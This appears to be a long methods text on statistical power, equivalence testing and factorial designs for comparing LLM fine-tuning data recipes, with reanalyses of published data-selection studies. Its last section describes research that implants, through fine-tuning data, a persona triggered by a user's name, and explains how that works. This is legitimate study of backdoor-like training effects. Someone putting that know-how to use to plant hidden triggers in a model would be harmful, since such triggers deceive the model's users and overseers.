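With many runs, a difference is significant at the 5% level if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference is δ, the observed differences scatter around δ in a bell curve, and 80% of them lie above the point 0.84 standard errors below δ. The study has 80% power when that point falls exactly on the significance threshold, so that δ − 0.84 SE = 1.96 SE, or δ = 2.8 SE. Substituting for SE and solving for n gives

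n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7σ²/δ².

Here n is the number of runs per recipe, σ the standard deviation across runs of the same recipe, and δ the true difference in expected score. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84 and the multiplier rises to 21. Since δ is squared, detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs.

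The same equation gives the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true difference that a study of a given size would detect with 80% power. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports this value, calculated as 2.8 standard errors, beside its null results so readers can see how large an effect each test could have missed.

The derivation treats σ as known, but a team with few runs must estimate it from those runs. The threshold then rises from 1.96 standard errors to 2.31 with five runs per recipe and 2.78 with three. Adding one run per recipe to the formula's answer corrects for this fairly well down to about five runs. In the six-run example, σ² is 0.06 and δ is 0.3, so the formula gives 10.5 and the correction raises it to about 11. Below five runs, the exact calculation, which uses the noncentral t distribution, gives noticeably larger detectable effects than the formula.

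### Test questions do not replace runs

The n in the formula counts training runs, however many questions each model answers. If training contributes variance σT² and a single evaluation contributes v, then averaging K evaluations of every run gives

σ² = σT² + v/K.

More evaluation shrinks only the second term. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compared game-playing agents with and without memory and calculated that detecting a gap of 5 points would take 43 seeds. Evaluating each agent three times reduced this only to 36. Those two figures imply that evaluation accounted for about a quarter of the variance, so the comparison would still need about 33 seeds even with unlimited evaluation.

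Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) tested this in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*. They fine-tuned a speech-recognition model with six seeds and measured the ratio of its error rate for the worst-served accent group to its error rate for the best-served one. When they enlarged the test set from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the confidence interval for a single model became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22. By the formula above, detecting a difference of 0.5 in this ratio would take 94 seeds per configuration, which is more than Ginjala and colleagues expect anyone to train.

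A confidence interval that leaves out variation between training runs can be much too narrow. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, simulated comparisons in which seeds were the main source of variation. When they computed 95% intervals by resampling the test items while holding the trained models fixed, the intervals contained the true difference between the methods only about 53% of the time. Adding runs did not raise that percentage, because the intervals narrowed as the estimates improved.

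Pooling test questions across seeds leads to the same mistake. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of training a model on its own answers, using the ratio of problems lost to problems gained. Keeping the answers that match the correct solution gave ratios of 0.70, 0.74 and 0.45 over three seeds. Keeping the answers that most samples agree on gave 0.55, 1.53 and 1.33. The second method looked better on the first seed and worse on the other two. Pooling the problems from the last two seeds gives p = 0.0076, but Xu and colleagues do not use this result because it treats hundreds of problems as if they were independent training runs.

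Adding training runs cannot replace adding test questions either, because repeated runs on one benchmark support a claim only about that benchmark. In *Memory or a Clock?*, estimating the gap to within 5 points took 21 seeds for the 64 test maps themselves but 178 for maps in general. When the claim is only about the benchmark, the spread between runs already includes the noise in each run's answers, and a team that adds a separate allowance for the choice of questions will train too many models. In one of Knopov and Shvai's examples, that allowance would have raised the requirement from 5 runs per method to 20.

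### Six selection methods against random choice

In October 2024, Xia and colleagues published the best-known comparison of data selection methods with random selection. They doubted that methods developed on small data sets would still work on the pools that developers use in practice. One of their pools was OpenHermes 2.5, which has about a million mostly synthetic examples. The other was more than 440,000 real English conversations with ChatGPT, taken from WildChat-1M.

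The study tested six methods that score the data without a stronger outside model. Four rank examples individually. IFD and cross-entropy use the model's loss on the response. LESS picks examples whose effect on the model's weights resembles that of a chosen set of target examples, and SelectIT has language models rate the examples and gives more weight to confident ratings.

The other two methods select for diversity. DiverseEvol repeatedly adds the examples farthest from those already selected, and ZIP builds a set that a compression program cannot shrink much.

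Each method selected 10,000 examples from each pool. Xia and colleagues then fine-tuned two base models, Qwen2-7B and Llama3-8B, on every selection. For each combination of pool and base model, they trained once per method but drew five random subsets. They reported the average of six scores, one each for reasoning (BBH), school mathematics (GSM), programming (HumanEval) and general knowledge (MMLU), and two for instruction following (IFEval, under a strict and a loose rule).

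One data-selection study concluded that random selection did about as well as anything else. Readers can check this because the study included five random draws, which give an estimate of σ, the standard deviation between runs. Few selection studies provide one. On OpenHermes, the average scores for Qwen2-7B across the five draws were 57.04, 59.26, 58.29, 57.83 and 58.12, with a standard deviation of 0.80. For Llama3-8B they were 51.64, 52.77, 53.69, 54.01 and 52.89, with a standard deviation of 0.92.

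Xia and colleagues treated a gain of more than 1 point as substantial. To detect a 1-point gain with these values of σ, the formula gives 10.1 runs per arm for Qwen2-7B and 13.4 for Llama3-8B. Correcting for the small number of runs raises these to roughly 11 and 14. The next table gives the minimum detectable effects, calculated exactly, for smaller and larger experiments.

| Pool and base model | σ | 3 runs per arm | 5 runs per arm | 10 runs per arm | Runs per arm for a 1-point gain |
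|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes, Qwen2-7B | 0.80 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 11 |
| OpenHermes, Llama3-8B | 0.92 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 14 |
| WildChat, Qwen2-7B | 0.49 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 5 |
| WildChat, Llama3-8B | 0.62 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 7 |

Papers that repeat training runs at all often use three per arm, which is enough to reliably detect only differences of about 3σ or more. With the σ of 4.4 points that Kirouane and Petrocheilos found for their Greek reasoning models, detecting a 1-point gain would take about 300 runs per arm.

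The estimates of σ are rough. Five runs give a 95% interval for σ of 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, so the true value for Qwen2-7B on OpenHermes could be from 0.48 to 2.3. The number of runs needed to detect a 1-point gain could therefore be as low as 5 or as high as 84. The lower spread on WildChat may be due to chance.

### The published significance test

Xia and colleagues compared each method with random selection using a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the scores from two groups together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. They got p-values between 0.30 and 0.92, and concluded that none of the methods was better than random selection.

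The test appears to have pooled scores from different tasks. Ranking the seven numbers in a method's row (six scores and their average) against the 35 numbers in the rows for the five random subsets reproduces all six published p-values for Llama3-8B on OpenHermes. But these numbers differ mainly because the tasks differ. Llama3-8B scored about 63 on MMLU and 43 on strict IFEval whichever random subset it was trained on, so a method can improve on every task and still leave most of the ranks unchanged.

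If a selection method scored 3 points above the random average for Llama3-8B on every task, which would be an excellent result, the pooled test would give p = 0.15. A 5-point gain on every task would give p = 0.09. So if one of the six methods had been useful, the test could hardly have detected it.

A Mann-Whitney test on whole runs would not have worked either. With one run of a method and five random runs, the method's run has six possible ranks, so the one-sided p-value is 1/6 even if it comes first. By the same reasoning, a sixth random run would have fallen outside the range of the other five one time in three, so it means little that most methods scored within that range.

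A high p-value can also mean that the study was too small. In *Phantom Gains*, a pilot study with 112 problems recorded 24 changes in whether the model could solve a problem, but the comparison needed about 249 per method. Xu and colleagues say they would have wrongly concluded from the pilot that "the two methods do not differ".

### The comparison at run level

A t-test can compare the averages under the existing design if we assume that a method's scores vary between runs as much as random selection's do. The difference between the method's one run and the mean of five random-selection runs has standard error σ√(1 + 1/5), or 1.10σ. With σ estimated from five runs, the threshold for significance is 2.78 standard errors. A method must therefore differ from the random mean by about 2.4 points on Qwen2-7B and 2.8 on Llama3-8B. The table gives the differences on OpenHermes.

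| Method | Qwen2-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LESS | −2.6 | −2.2 |
| IFD | −3.0 | −4.3 |
| SelectIT | −0.1 | −1.2 |
| Cross-entropy | −4.1 | −5.4 |
| DiverseEvol | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| ZIP | +0.7 | −0.1 |

No method is significantly better than random selection, and five of the twelve results are significantly worse: IFD and cross-entropy on both models, and LESS on Qwen2-7B. With twelve comparisons, some might cross the threshold by chance. A strict correction divides the 5% error rate by twelve. If the two models share one σ of 0.87, this raises the threshold to about 3.8 points, and three results are still significantly worse than random selection: cross-entropy on both models and IFD on Llama3-8B.

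These deficits in the average score can come from a single benchmark. Qwen2-7B trained on the cross-entropy selection scored 55.0 on GSM, compared with 82.6 for the models trained on random subsets, and this gap accounts for its entire 4.1-point deficit. Averaged over the other five scores, it did slightly better than the random-subset models.

On WildChat, where σ was smaller, the thresholds are 1.5 and 1.9 points. Again no method was significantly better. LESS and IFD were worse on Qwen2-7B, and SelectIT was worse on Llama3-8B.

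Xia and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50,000 examples, and there two results do cross the threshold. With Qwen2-7B, DiverseEvol beat the random mean on OpenHermes by 2.5 points when it needed 2.2, and ZIP beat it on WildChat by 1.6 when it needed 1.5. The two sizes, two pools, two models and six methods make 48 comparisons. If no method had any effect, one would expect about one of the 48 to pass in the favourable direction, so two narrow successes are weak evidence. (Three of the 48 may not be separate results, since the Llama3-8B scores on WildChat for LESS, IFD and SelectIT are identical at both sizes on every task.)

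A rule that Xia and colleagues added after seeing these results did better. It groups examples by similarity, then selects by length within each group, which tends to favor long texts. With 10,000 examples and Llama3-8B, it beat the mean of the random runs by 3.2 points on OpenHermes and 2.2 on WildChat, passing both thresholds. It gave no clear gain on Qwen2-7B. With 50,000 examples, its lead on WildChat shrank to 1.3 points, below the 1.6-point threshold, and on OpenHermes it scored lower than the best random run. Selecting by length may help Llama3-8B when the training set is small, but confirming that would require a new experiment with repeated runs.

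The study's main weakness is that it has only one run per method. Comparing that run with five runs on random draws gives an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of about 3.3 points on Qwen2-7B, or 3.8 on Llama3-8B. For a true gain of 1 point, the chance is only 12–14%. Adding random draws would help only so much, because the method's single run would still contribute an error of σ. Even with unlimited draws, which would also settle the value of σ, a gain would have to be 2.2 to 2.6 points for the study to have 80% power.

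Xia and colleagues also adapted some of the methods they tested. They simplified DiverseEvol because the original would have needed more than a terabyte of memory. LESS is meant to select data for a particular task, but they gave it 1,000 random examples from the pool as its target, so their results provide little evidence of how well it works when the target is a particular task.

### Showing that a method is no better than random

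To show that selection does not help, a team can use *equivalence testing*, in which the null hypothesis is that it does. The method comes from pharmacology, where the maker of a generic drug has to show that the body absorbs it almost as well as the original. Before the experiment, the team chooses a margin M, the smallest difference it would care about. It then tries to reject two hypotheses, that the true difference is M or more and that it is −M or less, each at the 5% level. It can reject both exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −M and M. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test uses 5% in one tail.

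If the recipes are in fact equal, the number of runs needed for an 80% chance of establishing this is approximately

n = 2(1.645 + 1.28)²σ²/M² ≈ 17.1σ²/M².

Showing that two arms are equal to within 1 point on OpenHermes takes about 12 runs per arm for Qwen2-7B and 16 for Llama3-8B, including a correction for the small number of runs. That is about as many runs as detecting a 1-point gain takes.

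Somebody deciding whether to pay for a selection method only needs to know whether it beats random selection by more than M, not whether it is much worse. Ruling that out requires only one of the two tests, and the 1.28 becomes 0.84, so 9 and 11 runs per arm would be enough.

The results of Xia and colleagues rule out some gains of this size. With one run against five, the upper limit on a method's true advantage is its observed difference plus 1.9 points for Qwen2-7B or 2.2 for Llama3-8B. That limit is below 1 point for seven of the twelve results on OpenHermes. These are LESS, IFD and cross-entropy on both models, and SelectIT on Llama3-8B. DiverseEvol and ZIP remain undecided on both models, with upper limits from 2.0 to 3.3 points. The data therefore support a narrower conclusion than Xia and colleagues drew, which is that most of the methods that rank examples individually did not give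 a worthwhile gain on this pool. The methods that aim for diversity may have given one.

The equivalence margin has to be based on what matters in practice, not on the results, because anyone who has seen the data can find a margin wide enough to make two recipes "equivalent". *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* calculates the smallest margin that each of its null results would have satisfied, but treats it only as a limit on how large the effect could be.

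Manzoni (2026), in *MoE-Sieve*, used the procedure properly to test whether a model performs worse when developers fine-tune only the quarter of its specialised sub-networks that it uses most. He set a margin of 2 points in advance and trained eight seeds per arm for two models on three tasks. Five of the six comparisons established equivalence. The sixth did not, even though the average difference was only 0.3 points, because full fine-tuning had a standard deviation of 2.6 points between seeds and the 95% interval, from −2.0 to 2.6, extended beyond the margin.

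One of the five differences was also statistically significant. On a test of common sense, the cheaper procedure scored 0.73 points higher, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.93. The difference was real but smaller than the margin that Manzoni had decided would matter.

Knopov and Shvai began working on this subject after Knopov ran an inconclusive comparison of two ways of training an image model, with two runs of each. The scores differed by 0.006 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 did not establish that the methods were equivalent (p = 0.33). A later simulation showed that even if the methods were identical, the experiment had only about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence. It needed 12 runs of each method in that case, and about 42 if the true difference was as large as the observed one, because it takes more runs to show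 that a difference is below the margin when the two are close.

### Planning from a pilot study

Both formulas need a value for σ before the experiment starts. A team can estimate σ from a *pilot*, a small set of preliminary runs, but the estimate is often too low. Knopov and Shvai measured how often this happens, using a public collection of 1,000 copies of one small image classifier, each trained with a different seed. They repeatedly drew five runs per method as a pilot, computed the number of runs required for 80% power, and drew that many fresh runs for an equivalence test.

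Two-thirds of the pilots underestimated the number of runs needed. The tests succeeded 66% of the time with the wider of two margins and 60% with the narrower. Part of the shortfall comes from estimating a variance from so few runs, which would happen with any distribution. The rest comes from occasional very bad runs, which small pilots often miss. A pilot of ten runs in total has a 60% chance of containing none of the worst 5% of seeds.

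A simple remedy is to plan with the upper end of a one-sided 80% confidence interval for σ². This raised the success rates to 80% and 78%. It also raised the average number of runs, including the pilot, from 34 to 50 with the wider margin and from 77 to 121 with the narrower one.

A new study could use the five random draws of Xia and colleagues as a pilot. With the cautious value, it would need roughly 25 runs per arm instead of 11 to detect a 1-point gain for Qwen2-7B on OpenHermes, and 33 instead of 14 for Llama3-8B.

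The σ must also come from the same task and a similar training recipe. Knopov and Shvai analysed 25 versions of BERT, an early language model, pretrained with different seeds. After fine-tuning, the standard deviation of their scores was 0.2 points on one language task, 0.5 on another and 6.1 on a third that had only 277 test examples. Establishing equivalence within 1 point would take about five runs per method on either of the first two tasks and 636 on the third.

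When several methods share one random baseline, giving the baseline more runs than each method reduces the total needed, because every comparison uses it. For k methods, the most efficient design gives the baseline about √k times as many runs as each method. With six methods and Qwen2-7B's σ on OpenHermes, the uncorrected formula gives about 7 runs per method and 17 random draws for the baseline. The total is about 60 runs, compared with 71 if every arm has the same number. Xia and colleagues used 11 runs for this comparison.

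### Power in published language research

In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) found that several common language benchmarks were too small to reliably detect the improvements researchers were claiming. On SST-2, a test of whether a film review is positive, a new model had to beat the best existing one by about 1.0 point for a study to have 80% power, but the average claimed improvement was 0.6 points. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the published comparisons they examined had adequate power. Studies with human raters often had even less power, since the most common design had three people rate each of 100 items, which is too few to detect small differences.

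Card and colleagues also warned that low power exaggerates the effects that do reach significance. They calculated the size of test sets and rating studies but did not account for variation between training runs, so the problem in an alignment-data study is at least as serious as their figures indicate.

For *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) searched an archive of language-research papers in June 2021 and classified how 85 of them used random seeds in training. He judged the use risky in 48. Half of these used a single fixed seed, and the other half varied the seed only to produce a spread of scores for comparing models. The proportion of risky uses had not clearly fallen over the years. Zhou and colleagues still cited this count in 2025 as evidence of how researchers handle seeds.

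Limited compute is the usual reason for not repeating training runs. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which describes the training of AI research agents, answers "No" on statistical significance in its reporting checklist because its compute budget did not allow repeated runs. That reason is fair for a study that trains large agents, but weaker for selection studies like that of Xia and colleagues, where each run fine-tunes a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 10,000 examples and choosing the data can take more compute than training on it. Their version of DiverseEvol took five to seven days on eight high-end GPUs to select one training set.

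## What factorial designs measure that single-factor studies miss

A team with enough compute for a few dozen training runs also has to choose which recipes to train. DEITA tested its three properties separately and all together, but not in pairs. A factorial design includes the pairs and estimates each main effect more precisely for the same number of runs, though measuring the interactions precisely takes many more runs.

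### Eight data sets for three properties

Suppose a team wants to study complexity, quality and diversity in one experiment, with two levels of each, "average" and "high". This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, or *cells*, and each cell needs its own data set.

The team first scores every example in the pool for complexity and quality. For the cells with high complexity and average quality, it takes examples in the top fifth for complexity and the middle fifth for quality. If the two scores were unrelated, 4% of a pool of 300,000 would qualify. That is 12,000 examples, twice a budget of 6,000. For average diversity, the team draws 6,000 of these at random. For high diversity, it picks 6,000 that differ as much as possible from one another. It should then check that all four data sets with high complexity have about the same average complexity, and do the same for quality and diversity.

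The scores in this table are invented and contain no noise.

| Complexity | Quality | Diversity | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | Average | 5.8 |
| High | Average | Average | 6.0 |
| Average | High | Average | 6.0 |
| Average | Average | High | 5.9 |
| High | High | Average | 6.0 |
| High | Average | High | 6.3 |
| Average | High | High | 6.3 |
| High | High | High | 6.5 |

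The main effect of complexity is 0.2, which is the mean of the four scores with high complexity (6.2) minus the mean of the four with average complexity (6.0). The same calculation gives 0.2 for quality and 0.3 for diversity.

To measure the interaction between complexity and diversity, the team computes the effect of complexity at each level of diversity. The effect is 0.3 when diversity is high and 0.1 when it is average, so the interaction is 0.2. The interaction between quality and diversity is also 0.2. The interaction between complexity and quality is −0.2, which means each helps less when the other is high.

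A regression gives all of these at once. Let C, Q and D be +½ for a high level and −½ for an average one. Then

score = β₀ + β₁C + β₂Q + β₃D + β₄CQ + β₅CD + β₆QD + β₇CQD + error.

With this coding, β₁ to β₃ are the main effects and β₄ to β₆ are the two-factor interactions. The last coefficient, β₇, is the three-factor interaction, the amount by which the interaction of two factors changes with the third. For the invented scores the equation is

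score = 6.1 + 0.2C + 0.2Q + 0.3D − 0.2CQ + 0.2CD + 0.2QD.

Many researchers code the levels as 0 and 1 instead. The coefficient of D is then 0.1, because it measures the effect of diversity when complexity and quality are both at baseline. Anyone who reads that coefficient as the average effect of diversity will underestimate the average effect by two-thirds.

A one-factor-at-a-time study measures only these baseline effects, which are 0.2 for complexity, 0.2 for quality and 0.1 for diversity. Diversity would rank last, although it has the largest average effect. If the team then trained a final model with all three properties high, the gain would be 0.7, while the separate gains add up to only 0.5. The extra 0.2 would show that the properties interact, but not which of them do. Here it is the net result of two positive interactions and a negative one. With other numbers, the interactions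 could cancel completely, and the gains would appear to be additive.

### Why combinations save runs

In a factorial experiment with N runs, half the runs have each factor at its high level and half have it at its low level. A main effect is the difference between two means of N/2 runs, so its variance is

σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N.

This does not depend on the number of factors, because every run counts towards every main effect.

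A one-factor-at-a-time study with k factors has k + 1 arms: the baseline and one arm for each change. If it divides N runs equally, each arm gets N/(k + 1), and the difference between a changed arm and the baseline has variance

2σ²/(N/(k + 1)) = 2(k + 1)σ²/N.

With three factors, this variance is 8σ²/N, so a study that varies one factor at a time needs twice as many runs as the factorial experiment for the same precision. With five factors, it needs three times as many. If the shared baseline gets the best share of runs, the three-factor study still needs 1.87 times as many.

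For Qwen2-7B trained on examples from OpenHermes, where the standard deviation was 0.80 points, a comparison needs about 11 runs per arm to detect a 1-point gain with 80% power. Testing three factors one at a time would therefore take 44 runs across four arms. A factorial experiment could test all three with 24 runs, three in each of eight cells.

When the factors interact, though, the two designs measure different things. The factorial experiment estimates a property's main effect, which is its effect averaged over the other factors' levels. The one-at-a-time study estimates a simple effect, which is the property's effect at one fixed setting of the other factors, in this case the baseline. *Design of experiments with multiple independent variables* (2009) treats the choice between main effects and simple effects as one consideration in choosing a design. A developer who will certainly use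 the baseline settings for everything else needs only the simple effects. To estimate one from the three-factor experiment, the developer would compare two cells of N/8 runs each, with a variance of 16σ²/N. This is twice the variance of the one-at-a-time study, so the factorial design would need twice as many runs for the same precision.

Medical researchers who test two treatments in one trial also have to choose between keeping the number of patients low and finding out whether the treatments interact. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* (Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that gave patients fish oil or a placebo and also aspirin or a placebo, to see whether either treatment prevented growths in the bowel. Every patient counted in both comparisons, on the assumption that neither treatment changed the effect of the other. Kahan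 and colleagues advise researchers to state in advance which of the two aims they have. Detecting an interaction takes a larger trial than testing each treatment on that assumption.

### What it costs to measure an interaction

An interaction is a difference between two differences. To estimate the one between complexity and diversity, the team sorts its N runs into four groups of N/4 according to the levels of those two factors. It computes the effect of complexity at each level of diversity and subtracts one from the other. All four group means contribute error, so the variance is

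4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N.

The standard error of a two-factor interaction is twice that of a main effect, so detecting the interaction takes four times as many runs as detecting a main effect of the same size. A three-factor interaction compares all eight cells and has a variance of 64σ²/N.

Interactions are often smaller than main effects, which further increases the number of runs needed to detect them. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2023) assumes that an interaction of interest is half as large as the main effect. Its standard error is twice as large, so the ratio of effect to error is a quarter of the main effect's. The required number of runs grows with the inverse square of that ratio, so the interaction needs 16 times as many. The table applies his three cases to a hypothetical quality filter, with and without duplicates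 removed.

| Filter's effect with duplicates | Filter's effect without duplicates | Main effect | Interaction | Runs for the interaction, relative to the main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 16 times |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 4 times |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | The same |

The number 16 thus depends on an assumption about the world, unlike the doubled standard error, which follows from the design. With the 24 runs planned for Qwen2-7B, the team could reliably detect only interactions of about 2 points or more. Detecting an interaction of half a point would take about 325 runs.

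Gelman also calculates that a study with 80% power for the main effect has 10% power for an interaction half as large. Studies that find the interaction to be significant overestimate it, on average, by a factor of more than three. A paper that reports no overall gain from a data filter but a significant gain "for complex requests only" may well overestimate that gain, especially if the researchers tried several subgroups.

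Interactions are usually harder to detect than main effects, although some textbooks give the impression that they are not. With levels coded as −1 and +1, all the coefficients in the regression have the same standard error, so equal coefficients have equal power. But under this coding the main-effect coefficient is half the main effect, while the interaction coefficient is a quarter of the interaction. Jones (2025), in *Do factorial designs really provide equal power for interactions as main effects?*, worked out that the coefficients are equal only if each treatment does nothing alone and has its whole effect in combination with the other. In his simulation, three cells had a mean of 0.5 and the fourth had a mean of 2.5, and the power was 82–83% for both main effects and the interaction. Jones considers this pattern contrived. The interaction coefficient has the same size but the opposite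 sign when either treatment alone gives the full gain and adding the other gives nothing more, as would happen with two filters that remove the same bad examples.

The same arithmetic applies to follow-up studies. Suppose one team shows that a filter works, using five runs per arm, and another suspects that the gain disappears when the pool contains no duplicates. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, the second study needs at least twice as many observations per cell to have the same power. That is at least 10 runs in each of four cells, or 40 in total, compared with 10 in the first study. If removing duplicates reduces the gain by only 70%, the follow-up needs four times as many runs per cell as the first study, or 80 in total.

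Researchers often make a faulty inference, also described by Data Colada, instead of testing the difference between effects directly. They find a significant effect under one condition but not under another, and conclude that the condition matters. Suppose a filter gains 0.40 on one pool and 0.25 on another, each with a standard error of 0.15. Only the first gain is significant, but the difference between the two gains is 0.15 with a standard error of 0.21, which is not significant.

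### Do DEITA's gains add up?

Liu and colleagues measured gains on MT-Bench of 0.43 for complexity, 0.35 for quality and 0.35 for diversity. These add up to 1.13, but the model trained on all three gained only 0.62. Taken at face value, the shortfall of 0.51 means the properties partly substitute for one another.

To find its standard error, write the shortfall in terms of the individual runs. Let C, Q, D and A be the scores for complexity, quality, diversity and all three, R the ordinary random baseline, and R′ the separate baseline for diversity. Then

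shortfall = (C − R) + (Q − R) + (D − R′) − (A − R) = C + Q + D − A − R − R′.

The shortfall is calculated from six single runs, each with variance σ², so its standard error is √6 × σ, or about 2.45σ. It exceeds two standard errors only if σ is below about 0.10. Under the assumptions used earlier for MT-Bench, random variation in the answers and their grades would bring σ to about 0.10 even without any variation from training. The shortfall is therefore compatible with gains that simply add.

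Even if the shortfall is real, it may not come from an interaction. It could arise because diversity was measured against a separate baseline, and a gain over one baseline may not carry over to the other. The two baselines scored almost the same on DEITA's main pool, but on the weaker pool the diversity baseline scored 4.34 and the ordinary one 4.93, a difference larger than most of the gains in the study.

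MT-Bench's limited scale could also reduce the combined gain, although the maximum grade of 10 accounts for little of the reduction. If each property closed a fixed share of the gap to 10, the three together would raise the score to 6.87, compared with 6.97 if their separate gains added up. The base model may impose a ceiling below 10. Vicuna-13B, tuned from the same LLaMA-1 model on 125,000 examples, scored 6.39.

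Another explanation is that the selections overlap. Suppose that raising either complexity or quality by one unit adds 0.3 to the score, with no interaction. If selecting for one property also raises the other by half a unit, each selection adds 0.45, and the two gains sum to 0.90. Raising both properties by one unit adds only 0.60. The sum is larger because it counts part of each property's benefit twice.

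The fixed budget adds to this, because choosing examples by their combined score selects less strongly for each property than choosing by that property alone. If complexity and quality are independent and follow bell curves, the top 2% of a pool by one score lies on average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean on that score. The top 2% by the sum of the two scores lies only 1.7 above the mean on each. If gains are proportional to how far the chosen examples lie above the mean, this difference alone would account for 0.23 of the shortfall.

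A factorial experiment with matched levels would avoid the problems with the baseline, the overlap and the dose. It would need eight runs, one per cell, instead of the six in this calculation, and would cut the standard error of each property's effect from 1.41σ to 0.71σ. But with one run per cell, it would give no direct estimate of σ, and each two-factor interaction would still have a standard error of 1.41σ.

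### Clustering and four quality metrics

Xia and colleagues' experiment has a factorial structure, although they did not analyse it as one. They tested four methods that rank examples individually, each with and without a clustering step, on two base models, which gives 16 cells with one run each. The clustering step groups the OpenHermes pool by similarity and takes the highest-ranked examples from each group, so that the selection covers the whole pool.

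The table shows how much clustering changed the average benchmark score, in percentage points, and how the clustered selections compared with the mean of five random selections.

| Ranking method | Change from clustering, Qwen2-7B | Change from clustering, Llama3-8B | Clustered minus random, Qwen2-7B | Clustered minus random, Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LESS | +0.9 | +0.5 | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| IFD | −0.5 | +2.4 | −3.5 | −1.9 |
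| SelectIT | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −1.4 |
| Cross-entropy | +3.2 | +4.9 | −0.9 | −0.5 |

Xia and colleagues conclude from these changes that diversity matters more than quality. The main effect of clustering, averaged over all eight pairs, is 1.4 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 2.4 if these runs vary as much as the random selections did. But much of the effect comes from cross-entropy. Without that method, the average is 0.5 points and the interval includes zero.

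The effect of clustering seems to depend on the ranking method. Testing that interaction, again using the variation between random selections, gives a p-value of about 0.04. This evidence is suggestive at best because it rests on single runs, a rough estimate of σ and a hypothesis formed after seeing the numbers.

The individual benchmarks also complicate the result for cross-entropy. On Qwen2-7B, clustering raised the score on GSM, the school mathematics test, from 55.0 to 81.1, but lowered all five other scores, by 1.4 points on average. Cross-entropy favours long responses, so it may have left out a type of mathematics example that clustering restored. In that case, the gain would come from covering one missing subject rather than from diversity in general.

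In all eight comparisons, the clustered selection still scored below the random mean, although some of the gaps are tiny. Clustering seems to have reduced the harm from the ranking methods. These results do not show that a set more diverse than a random one would be better, because no arm chose examples at random within clusters while allocating them across clusters for extra diversity.

It is also unclear what "more important" means here. The size of a main effect depends on how far apart the experimenter sets the levels, and adding clusters and switching to a better quality metric have no common unit. Experimenters could fairly compare the gain from each change at the same cost, but the ranking methods would first have to measure quality well enough to improve on random selection.

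### Old bird names and modern ones

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (November 2026) report a much clearer interaction in *Homeopathic Learning*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on requests to name a bird. When the user was called Michael, the answer was one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* that are no longer in use, such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk". When the user was James or Alice, the answer was a name from the same book that is still in use, such as "Sharp-shinned Hawk".

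Earlier work found that training GPT-4.1 on the old names makes it write as if it were living in the 19th century, even about unrelated subjects. Clarke and colleagues tested for this by asking each trained model ten general questions, with Michael's name or another name in the prompt. A language model judged whether each answer had the 19th-century persona.

After training on 600 examples with old names, Qwen3-8B showed the persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. When the researchers added 20,000 examples with modern names to those 600, the rate rose to 71.9% for Michael but stayed low for other users. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google, reached 77.3%.

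The results can be read as a 2×2 experiment whose factors are the presence of old names and the presence of modern names. Training on modern names alone gave a rate of at most 4.9%, in a separate series with 5,000 examples. The old names therefore raised the rate by at least 67 points when modern names were present and by at most 8.1 points when they were absent, an interaction of at least 59 points. Someone who tested each kind of name separately would have concluded that neither has much effect. This is close to the pattern that Jones called contrived.

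More training does not explain the result. In the series with 5,000 examples, the persona was most common at intermediate shares of old names, even though the size of the data set stayed the same. Gemma-3-4b-it also reached only 7.7% when the researchers kept the total number of examples and training steps the same but included just 100 old names. Clarke and colleagues found their judge lenient, so the absolute rates may be too high, but leniency alone would not produce such a large gap between the cells.

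They explain the effect with a small regression model. In the examples with old names, the bird question and the name Michael always occur together, so either could account for the old-fashioned answer. Statisticians call this *aliasing*. The examples with modern names contain the bird question without Michael and without the old-fashioned answer, so they rule out the question as the cause.

Let t be the weight that training puts on the question and s the weight on the name, with a total of 1 producing the full persona. There are n_old examples with old names and n_new with modern ones. *Ridge regression*, which fits the data while penalising large weights, chooses t and s to minimise

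n_old(1 − t − s)² + (a + n_new)t² + c·s².

The constants *a* and *c* represent the penalty, which has the same effect as adding *a* examples with only the question and *c* examples with only the name, none of which show the persona. Clarke and colleagues assume that *a* is much smaller than *c*, because the question and the answer's format make up most of an example and the name is only one word. Changing the response through the question therefore takes a smaller weight and incurs a smaller penalty.

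At the minimum, n_old(1 − t − s), (a + n_new)t and c·s are all equal. Solving for s gives

s = 1 / (1 + c/n_old + c/(a + n_new)).

The test prompts contain Michael's name but no question about birds, so s alone determines how much the persona appears. Clarke and colleagues chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With these values, 600 old names alone give s = 0.03, and adding 20,000 modern names raises it to 0.28. This roughly ninefold increase shows how the mechanism can work, but the figures are not predictions of the measured rates.

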